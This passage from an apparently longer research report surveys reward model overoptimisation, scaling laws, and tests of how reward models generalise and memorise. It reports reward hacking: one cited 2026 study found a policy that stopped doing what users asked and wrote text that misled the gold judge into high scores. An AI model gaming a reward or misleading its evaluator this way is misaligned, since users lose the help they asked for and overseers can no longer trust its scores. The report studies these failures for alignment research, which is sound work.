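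The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence for it than a good fit to data already collected.

In these experiments, PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n, as measured by KL divergence, for the same gain. Best-of-n picks among answers that the starting policy already writes, while each PPO step changes the policy left by the previous step. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL limit that is safe for one method is safe for the other. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

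### What moved the peak

Optimising against larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew.

More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results a lot, while training four times on the same 2,000 made no difference. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever combination of size and data produced that loss, and they found weak support for this.

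The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. With only two policies compared, this is weak evidence that stronger policies are no better at exploiting a reward model. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and that their curves might not hold for models that could.

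The result for the KL penalty casts the most doubt on standard practice. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence but didn't change the gold score at any given KL divergence, so stopping training earlier would have had the same effect. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The team cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings, and ran their other experiments without a penalty.

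### Why the gold score falls

If the proxy's errors were simple noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would not fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score two points above the mean on the proxy will average one point above the mean on the gold score, and answers four points above will average two. This is the benign case in Kwa and colleagues' analysis, where errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

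Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift and, like Zhao, give the example of a reward model that has learned to favour longer answers. They suggest that noise makes α lower than the slope of the proxy score, and that distribution shift accounts for most of β. If so, the smaller β of larger proxies means they generalise better to unfamiliar answers.

This interpretation is plausible, but the curves don't establish it. Replying to *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao's forum post about the paper, a reader doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Gao answered that some of the noise could be separated cleanly but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

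If distribution shift is the cause, retraining the proxy on the policy's latest answers should help. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for k rounds of retraining. If the constants stay the same and each round covers an equal share of the total d, the final gold score rises by β d log k. The best achievable score is then k times the single-round peak, because each round can gain as much as the first. The team acknowledged that these gains can't continue indefinitely.

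In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 70 and 160 million. Overoptimisation decreased each round, but for most methods the gains diminished after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could be optimised, while policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. New comparisons therefore reduce a proxy's errors, but less fully than the formula's assumptions would imply.

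### A 2026 law for the amount of data

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons, so a developer with ten times the data did not know how much further to optimise. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a rule for the height of the peak.

They start from a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers suitable. A policy can use M comparisons and may move at most K nats from its starting point. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

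> σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The best of m normal draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, and picking it takes about log m nats, so K nats give a gain of about σ√(2K). The data limits the gain in a similar way, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the policy has no information about the others. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that achieves this gain up to a constant factor, by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers.

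The bound grows very slowly with data. With σ and p both 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the bound by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2. The bound also suggests that there is nothing to gain from a K much larger than log(pM). For best-of-n, this means that n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

To test the rule, the team used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold model and trained proxies from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Another Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, giving 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Because the number of pairs per prompt stayed fixed, the smallest set covered only two prompts, and adding data meant adding prompts. The team then applied best-of-n, with n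 up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy.

For the 0.6-billion proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten training sets. A line in √M explained 80%, and a line in M 57%. The rule held up in several variations:

- With the larger proxies, it explained 98.9% (1.7 billion parameters) and 97.2% (4 billion).
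- When the team drew labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, the fit was slightly worse, at about 95% to 96%.
- Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy scores made almost no difference. This reweighting approximates the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem.

These results clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to the data or to its square root. They are weaker evidence that gains grow with the square root of the logarithm in particular. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for the proposed rule, and it did slightly better than the rule when that proxy's labels were noisy. The team's statistical tests favoured the square root of the logarithm for the larger proxies with clean labels.

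The 2026 work matches the 2022 curves early in optimisation, where the gold score rises in proportion to √K. The 2022 curves also describe the later fall in the gold score, which the 2026 theory does not explain. In that theory, an ideal proxy scores every unexamined answer as average, so further optimisation neither helps nor harms. The 2026 experiments still use real proxies, whose errors can lower the gold score, but the rule covers only the best point on each optimisation path. The 2026 formula also has no minimum amount of data, whereas Gao and colleagues saw almost no learning below 2,000 comparisons. Their smallest proxies were tiny by current standards and came from an older family of models, which may account for some of the difference.

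The theory also omits most of what this report means by generalisation. It treats rewards as independent, so a comparison between two answers carries no information about a third. Yet all the answers in the test were new and written for prompts outside the training set, so a proxy that had learned only about its training answers would have been useless. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure of how answers overlap between prompts, and so of how well preference data carry over, but they don't estimate it. The logarithmic rule may well be right, but its good fit can't confirm the explanation, because the proxies succeeded by generalising to new answers, which the theory leaves out.

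The team chose among or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so they did not test the larger shifts that PPO can cause. They list policy training and human preferences as future work.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and similar methods also suffer from over-optimisation, even though they have no proxy for a policy to exploit during training. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven strengths of the KL constraint. As the better standard, they used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

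The share of comparisons the trained models won rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a loose constraint, models often did best after a quarter of a single pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these results don't distinguish between the two 2022 formulas.

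Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. DPO's loss depends only on how much training has changed the probability of A relative to that of B. Because the labels are tied, the loss is lowest when both probabilities have changed by the same factor. It is therefore just as low if training moves all the probability to C as if it leaves A and B at 50% each. In PPO, the policy would begin to produce C, and the KL penalty would discourage this. DPO never samples from the policy, so its loss does not penalise the shift. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, the team found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted probability to sequences that were not in the data.

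This fits the earlier theoretical result that offline methods need wider coverage. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites experiments in which both online and offline methods overoptimised, but offline methods deteriorated more. It suggests the same cause, which is that the constraint in offline methods acts only on answers in the dataset. Dropping the separate reward model therefore doesn't solve the generalisation problem, and it removes one of the checks on it.

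### Whether the simulated judge can stand in for people

A simulated judge costs less than human labelling and can score every answer a policy produces, which made the curves possible. But if the answers get worse in a way the gold model can't detect, the gold score won't fall. Gao and colleagues listed the likely correlation between reward models as a limitation, and added that their design leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want. All their models came from the GPT-3 family. Their gold model was also a learned reward model, trained on people's comparisons of ordinary answers, so it was extrapolating when it scored the strange answers of a heavily optimised policy.

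*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated judges with paid human raters. The simulated raters, which were prompted language models, agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, while a fourth person agreed 66% of the time. They cost $12 per thousand comparisons instead of $300. When the reward model was trained on human labels, output quality showed the familiar rise and then fall as optimisation continued. When the labels came from one consistent GPT-4 prompt, quality did not fall, and best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. The fall returned when the team used 13 different simulated raters and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

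A simulated judge can match people's choices about as well as another person does and still lead to the wrong conclusion about overoptimisation. Dubois and colleagues suggest that inconsistent labels make a worse reward model, which the policy can then exploit sooner. Noise can't be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall even with perfectly consistent labels. Their proxies were much smaller than the gold model, which may have been enough to cause the fall. The human results show that the rise and fall also happens outside simulation. The position of the peak is harder to generalise from simulation, because it depends on how noisy the labels are and how far the proxy falls short of the judge.

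*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) gave concrete grounds for the fear that a gold model shares the proxy's blind spots. It repeated the 2022 design with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as proxies. Proxies that gave a score directly behaved as in 2022. Larger ones delayed the fall in the gold score and raised its peak, but the score eventually fell for every size, and a KL penalty did not prevent this.

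Training against proxies with 4 and 8 billion parameters that reasoned in writing before scoring kept raising the gold score, most quickly late in training. But in all of the roughly 100 outputs the team inspected from one policy, it had stopped doing what users asked and was writing text that misled the gold judge into a high score. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against this trick didn't help. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, on a public benchmark, where this policy, trained from a model with 8 billion parameters, beat a much stronger baseline about 90% of the time in creative writing.

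Judged by the gold score alone, this reward model would have seemed to generalise well under heavy optimisation. The policy's behaviour is also the kind of active manipulation that Gao and colleagues had thought their own models too weak to carry out. The proxies' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict which policies would lose gold score, either. The 14-billion-parameter proxy that scored directly agreed with the gold judge slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), yet only the policies trained against it lost gold score.

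The reasoning proxies had learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. They take this as evidence that access to the judge's reasoning makes a proxy more effective. That access may also have made the proxy's mistakes more like the gold judge's, so that the policy could find answers that both models scored too highly. A gold model can measure overoptimisation only where its mistakes differ from the proxy's, and training the proxy to imitate it more closely reduces those differences.

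## Tests on unfamiliar prompts, answers and preferences

When a policy drifts during training, the length, style and content of its answers change together, so a falling gold score doesn't show which change the reward model failed to handle. Researchers separate these changes by training a reward model on one kind of data and testing how often it correctly ranks pairs of answers from another kind. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

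### New subjects

In an encouraging early test, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models at OpenAI on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. A model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with the labellers on 66.5% of the pairs of news summaries, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). A model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with them on 62.4%.

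The larger model therefore agreed with labellers about as often as they agreed with each other, though a model may be able to do better. If two labellers agree 66.9% of the time, a model that always picked the more popular summary would match an individual labeller between 67% and 79% of the time. The figure would be 67% if labellers split evenly on some pairs and were unanimous on the rest, and 79% if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

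The policy trained on Reddit posts also wrote good news summaries. Labellers rated them almost as highly as summaries from an equally large model fine-tuned on news, although the policy's were about half as long.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested much larger differences between training and test data than the difference between news and Reddit summaries, which are still the same task. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets and fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, an open-weight language model, as the reward model. It generalised successfully on many of the pairs. After training only on Python programming instructions, it ranked 84% of answers to US history questions correctly, which was 87% of the accuracy the team estimated it could reach if trained on history itself.

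The results were much worse on other test sets, which probed for particular mistakes. In a simplified example from the paper, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capitals, but mentions that capitals would earn the responder $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the answer that broke the instruction higher. They also favoured answers that repeated common misconceptions, and accurate answers when the prompt asked for inaccurate ones.

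These failures cast doubt on the reward model's successes. Clymer and colleagues compared it with a baseline that had no preference training and picked whichever answer the original language model predicted better. The trained reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of test examples, but with the correct labels on only 66%. A bad answer to a history question is often unusual text, so a reward model can do well on history by favouring familiar-looking text, but this method fails when the right answer is the unusual one.

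The cause of this tendency is less clear. If the reward models had learned it from their training pairs, it should have been strongest where the familiar answer was usually the preferred one, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship. They suggest instead that models learn features common in internet text, such as an agreeable persona, more easily during fine-tuning, but they call their evidence for this weak.

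The team made a benchmark from 15 of the hardest shifts between training and test data, and tried seven ways of tuning the model. Even the best method scored near or below chance on six of these shifts. Standard fine-tuning on data like the test data averaged 94% accuracy, so the model could do the test tasks. But the original training data was consistent with rewarding any of several features, and the fine-tuned model often learned to reward the wrong one.

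### New prompts and new answers

Clymer and colleagues changed prompts and answers together. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, changed them separately. They took a small public reward model trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons and used machine translation to put the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The accuracies for translated text are averages over the three languages:

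| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

The reward model lost two points on unfamiliar prompts and more than six on unfamiliar answers. Some of the larger loss may come from the translation, which can blur the difference between two summaries. But the researchers also found a larger loss for answers than for prompts when they inserted, deleted and replaced words at random.

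Reinforcement learning mainly changes the answers, so this asymmetry is a problem for RLHF. The reward model's confidence was also a poor indicator of its mistakes. Its accuracy fell faster than its confidence when answers were mildly scrambled, and its confidence fell to match only when they were heavily scrambled. A policy early in training presumably produces mild changes of this kind.

Accuracy may fall only slightly on unfamiliar prompts because the reward model makes little use of the prompt, rather than because it generalises well. LeVine and colleagues found that accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompts were completely random words. A reward model that can still pick the better summary when the post is random words must be scoring the summary largely on its own. That works if the better summary is usually also the better-written one, and it would make the reward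 model look robust to any change of prompt.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested reward models on answers from optimised policies. When labellers compared pairs of summaries that were both written by policies trained on human feedback, the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time. A cruder measure of quality, the probability that a supervised model assigned to each summary, did no better than chance on these pairs. Implicit reward models seem more fragile. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites losses of up to 7% on answers from a different policy.

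### New languages

Most preference data are in English, so developers would like to know whether they need to collect more in every other language. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, took 86,000 English preference pairs and translated them by machine into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a reward model on each version, starting from two multilingual language models with 3 billion parameters, and tested it on translations of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

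| Test language | Llama, trained in that language | Llama, trained in English | Qwen, trained in that language | Qwen, trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

Reward models trained on English scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 4 points on average. Hong and colleagues think this is because English training changed the base model's internal representations least, so the reward model kept more of what the base model had already learned about all five languages.

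Despite its higher average, the English-trained Llama model got only 54.7% right on ordinary Chinese chat, against 68.7% for the Chinese-trained one. Its average was higher because it was 27 points better on reasoning, a category made up largely of mathematics and programming. The Qwen models show the same pattern. Without the reasoning category, the Chinese-trained model scores 2 to 3 points higher for both Llama and Qwen.

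The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the other languages, because their training data were machine translations. Training on preference data written and judged by Korean speakers, for example, might have given better results. Because the test labels came from an English benchmark, the study can't show whether people in Korea or Italy want different answers from people in the United States.

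To test whether the result mattered for training, the team used the reward models to label a policy's own answers, then trained the policy on those labels with DPO. Labels from the English reward model improved the policy in all four languages and worked at least as well as labels from the target-language reward models, according to a language-model judge.

A reward model can beat one trained on translated data and still judge other languages less well than English. Hong and colleagues found that ArmoRM, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.4% in English, 80.1% in Spanish and 69.6% in Chinese. Later work suggests that the gap persists but depends on the language and the model. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on widely used languages were often unreliable on Indic languages with little training text. *CroCo* (2026) reported better results with a newer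 reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which beat earlier baselines on a benchmark translated into 23 languages.

### New preferences

In all these tests, one answer in each pair would be better for almost anyone. A reward model can therefore do well even if its scores depend little on what the person asked for. Zhou and Li designed RMGAP so that this approach fails.

The dataset was built from 3,371 prompts in existing benchmarks for chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each prompt, language models wrote four answers in clearly different styles, each a combination of levels on five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Another model then read the four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that answer would be the best of the four, without naming the style. Finally, a model paraphrased each new prompt twice. After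 quality checks, 1,097 instances remained, with 4,388 answers and 13,164 prompts.

The armed-robbery instance, mentioned earlier, looks like this:

| What the prompt asks for | The answer that should win |
|---|---|
| A precise, objective definition for documents in a criminal case | Two formal sentences |
| A conversational explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop, with examples they can relate to | A long, chatty answer that imagines a man waving a gun in a bank |
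| Just the basics, without legal jargon, for someone who has never heard of it | Three short, informal sentences |
| A detailed legal analysis of the elements of the crime, how offenders commit it and why penalties are severe | A long, formal paragraph that lists the elements |

Each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers in the same order, so it would get exactly 50% of the pairwise comparisons right and put the right answer first 25% of the time.

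Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models on three measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model ranks the intended answer above one of the others. Best-of-four accuracy is the share of cases in which it ranks the intended answer above all three others. Consistency is the share of cases in which it ranks all four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt.

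| Judge | Pairwise | Best-of-four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank the answers | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| A fixed ranking that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| A random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

The models in the first two rows have the best pairwise and best-of-four scores of any tested. They differ greatly in size, which a later section discusses. Both clearly use the prompt, since they put the right answer first about twice as often as a fixed ranking would, but half the time they choose an answer that suits someone else.

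Zhou and Li stress that good pairwise accuracy doesn't guarantee good selection among several answers. If the three comparisons were independent, a model with 70% pairwise accuracy would rank the intended answer first only 34% of the time. The actual figure is 49%, so the model's errors must be concentrated in certain prompts, where the intended answer loses to several others.

Consistency is useful only if the reward model is also accurate, as the fixed ranking shows. Two implicit reward models in the test had consistencies of 56% and 59%, about the same as the Skywork model, but pairwise accuracies of only 54% to 55%. The measure is also strict. A reward model that swaps the third and fourth answers when the wording changes counts as inconsistent, even though best-of-n would pick the same answer.

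The Skywork model did best on chat and safety, with about 73% pairwise accuracy, and worst on reasoning, with 66%. The reasoning answers all had to be correct, so any preference between them could depend only on style. Zhou and Li suggest that proofs and code allow less variation in style, which makes the differences harder to detect.

Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the benchmark. In the armed-robbery instance, a lawyer who needed a precise definition might well prefer the fourth answer, which sets out the elements of the crime. The same answer contains almost nothing about how offenders operate, though its prompt calls for that. Language models checked every instance and the researchers inspected a fifth by hand, but they don't report how accurate people would be, so it is hard to say how far 70% is from the highest achievable accuracy.

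Zhou and Li also acknowledge that language models wrote all the answers and the new prompts, that the benchmark is only in English, and that its five scales leave out things like culture and personal background. They didn't train a policy, so they don't know whether a reward model with a higher score would produce a better policy.

RMGAP also tests only the easier case, where each prompt contains enough information to work out what the person wants. A perfect score would not show how a reward model handles prompts that lack this information.

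### Harder tasks

If checking work is easier than doing it, a reward model trained on easy problems may recognise good solutions to harder problems that its labellers could not solve. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained policies and reward models on levels 1 to 3 and tested them on 500 problems from all five levels. Their main reward models judged each step of a solution as well as the final result.

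The reward model worked well for choosing among answers. The policy wrote many solutions to each problem, and each solution counted as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the solution's reward. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a policy with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of the test problems. Policies of that size trained on the same levels solved 43% to 46% with a simple majority vote over 256 solutions. The advantage over majority voting was larger on hard problems than on easy ones.

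This weighted vote also beat best-of-n, which picks the solution with the highest score. Sun and colleagues suggest overoptimisation as a possible reason. In a vote, one overrated solution has little effect unless many others reach the same answer.

The results for reinforcement learning are much weaker. Sun and colleagues trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on problems of all levels, using the reward model as the only source of reward on the hard ones. The best policy solved 34.0% of the whole test, compared with 28.8% before reinforcement learning and 33.0% for an earlier system trained on all levels. But most of the gain was on easy problems. On hard problems, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, while reinforcement learning on easy problems alone, using known answers and no reward model, reached 15.3%. The percentages imply that the test had 262 hard problems, of which the policies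 solved 39, 42 and 40 respectively.

Adding hard problems scored by the reward model worsened the results of one method, an iterative form of DPO. The policy solved 42 hard problems when trained on only the easy ones, but 28 when the hard ones were added. The team also decided when to stop each run by checking the policy's performance against true answers to a validation set that included hard problems. A developer without those answers could not do this, and might train past the point of best performance.

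Results in programming were similar to those for choosing among solutions in mathematics. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory exercises and used it to pick the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. This raised the share of interview-level problems that a 34-billion-parameter policy fully solved to 10.7%, from 3.3% with one program per problem. The number of competition problems it fully solved rose from none to 3 out of 100.

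Later work gives a mixed picture:

- *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) trained reward models to judge individual steps in mathematics only. They were better than ordinary ones at picking solutions to mathematics problems. On graduate-level science questions and programming, the smaller of two models was better at code and worse at science, while the larger one was the reverse.
- *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studied value models, which predict the reward a policy will earn. On harder competition problems than those in training, a value model that wrote out its reasoning had less than half the squared error of one that output only a number. The advantage was much smaller on familiar problems. This says which design copes better with the shift, but not that either is accurate enough to train on.

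All of these experiments measured accuracy against answers that people had already worked out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that this is impossible for the tasks where easy-to-hard generalisation matters most. If nobody can tell whether a piece of research is right, developers have to predict, rather than measure, how a reward model will generalise to it. Success on MATH makes such generalisation more plausible, but competition problems have definite answers and solutions that can be checked step by step, and many research questions have neither.

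### What a fixed test leaves out

Reward models generalise fairly well to new subjects and to other widely used languages, as long as the signs of a good answer stay the same. They do much worse when those signs change, such as when the right answer looks unusual or depends on who is asking. Results on harder problems fall in between, since reward models can help choose among solutions but have shown little benefit for training on unlabelled problems. Much of this evidence comes from small or old models, but RMGAP, the newest of these tests, still finds large errors in current ones.

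Even the good results come from fixed sets of answers, without a policy being optimised against the reward model. Such tests can easily miss the rare, overrated answers described earlier, which optimisation can make common. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that during RLHF a reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the RLHF training prompts, so its accuracy on other data may be misleading.

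The two kinds of test gave very different results in the OpenAI summarisation project. The final reward model agreed with human preferences on unfamiliar news articles nearly as often as people agreed with each other. But when the team optimised policies heavily against an earlier version, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences, even though the policies were summarising Reddit posts, which it had been trained on.

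Choosing difficult examples can make a test somewhat more like a search. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, rewrote 1,000 benchmark prompts, collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models, and had ten reward models score them. For every two reward models, they picked the ten pairs of answers on which the two models' scores differed most and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which answer was better. The best reward model agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs and the worst on 24.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the highest pairwise accuracy on RMGAP, agreed on 37.6% and came seventh.

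The Skywork model's 37.6% agreement rate means that, at least in Claude's view, it was wrong in most of its sharpest disagreements with the other reward models. It doesn't mean that the model misjudges most answers. When two reward models disagree about a pair, one of them must be right, so the ten agreement rates average about 50% however good the models are. The result does show that a reward model can lead on one test of generalisation and do poorly on another. But Luo and colleagues searched a fixed pool of answers, whereas a policy in training can produce new ones.

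A more direct test measures the reward model on the policy's own answers throughout training, which is practical when an answer key exists. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this using a judge's probability that an answer is correct as the basis for the reward. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, from a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat. The reward had no prior access to the answer key or the policy's answers, so this is generalisation under optimisation. But the optimisation was fairly gentle. The policy learned by comparing eight answers to each problem, and in 57% of these groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which left it with almost nothing to learn from and few chances to exploit errors in the reward.

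## What reward models memorise and which shortcuts they learn

Transfer tests can show that a reward model fails on unfamiliar data, but not what it learned instead of the right standard. It may have memorised its training pairs, or it may have learned a shortcut, which is a feature such as length that tends to occur with good answers in the training data but doesn't make them good. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for both memorisation and shortcuts.

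### Measuring memorisation

Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares reward models that trained on a preference pair with similar models that did not:

> accuracy of models that trained on the pair − accuracy of models that did not

Accuracy here is the average probability that the models gave to the person's actual choice. Suppose the models that trained on a pair gave that choice 90%. If the models that didn't train on it gave 88%, they could predict the choice from what they learned on other pairs, and memorisation is only 2 points. If they gave 30%, the choice contradicts what the models learned on other pairs, and memorisation accounts for the 60-point difference. A difference near zero can also mean that both groups failed, so the team examined each group's accuracy as well.

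The team used two datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY, in which people chatted with language models and judged the answers. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries. Users began each conversation by scoring up to four answers from 1 to 100. These answers came from a pool of 21 language models, and the model with the highest score wrote all later answers. The English part of COMMUNITY has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. A single Llama model wrote all its answers, and users only picked the best of four.

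For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models, each with 1 billion parameters, on different subsets of the users. They trained 20 of the models on any given user's pairs and left those pairs out for the other five. Accuracy on new pairs peaked after one pass through the data, but the team trained for three passes to study memorisation. The final accuracy was 63% on PRISM and 69% on COMMUNITY.

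To find out what made a pair easy to learn or hard to predict, the team automatically labelled each pair with 84 features, such as length, emotion and refusal, and added information about the users and the conversation. They then used a small neural network to predict the accuracies from these features and calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

### Easy pairs, familiar writers and long answers

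On PRISM, reward models that had trained on a pair of answers were more accurate when the difference in user scores was larger. For models that had not trained on the pair, the difference hardly mattered except at the extremes, even though a pair scored 95 and 10 ought to be easier to judge than one scored 55 and 50. Verhoeven and colleagues call this pattern misallocated memorisation. They argue that a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only subtle or controversial ones.

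This is their least secure finding. For PRISM, the team included the difference between users' scores in the training loss, and they cite an earlier report that doing so improves results on clearly separated pairs but worsens them on similar ones. COMMUNITY has no scores, so they estimated the difference from how often each answer was chosen when several users saw the same answers. But when those users disagree, a reward model that doesn't know who is choosing can't predict both sides, so some of the link between clear preferences and training accuracy is unavoidable.

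There is more convincing evidence that reward models learn dataset artefacts, which are accidental patterns created by how the data was assembled. On PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were never shown the language models' names, but they could recognise their styles. They ranked the 21 language models much as users did (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.85), so judging an answer by which model wrote it usually predicted the user's preference. When a user preferred an answer from a generally unpopular language model, reward models did much worse if they had not trained on that pair of answers, but only moderately worse if they had.

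This shortcut is useless in RLHF, where one policy writes all the answers. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate when the same model had written both answers, although such pairs may also be harder because the answers are more alike. A developer who tests a reward model on answers from many models may therefore overestimate how well it can compare two answers from the policy.

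In COMMUNITY, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The team found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, and concluded that the models had memorised the group's traits through its prompts and preferences. A simpler possibility may also explain the result: the group's choices were unusual or inconsistent, so a reward model could get them right only by memorising them.

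The reward models relied on length and compliance most for pairs they had not seen. On PRISM, the features for length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the predicted accuracy on unseen pairs as on training pairs. The reward models also did well when people preferred an answer that complied with the request, and badly when people preferred a refusal. If a user asks whether a tomato is a fruit and prefers "Yes" to a three-paragraph explanation, a reward model that favours longer answers will get the pair wrong unless it has memorised it. In many of the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the user had preferred a very short answer, sometimes a single word.

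Agreement with the user mattered much less. The reward models did worse on unseen pairs when the user preferred the answer that accepted their framing without question, so the models had not learned to favour every kind of flattery.

All of these results are associations. The feature contributions describe how the small network predicted the reward models' accuracy, not what happened inside the reward models, and the network explained only 33% to 39% of the variation in memorisation. The estimates of accuracy on unseen pairs are noisy because each pair was held out from only five models. Training past the best point produced more memorisation than a developer would normally accept. The team repeated a smaller version of the PRISM experiment with 3-billion-parameter models and found that the same features mattered.

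### Surface features in models and people

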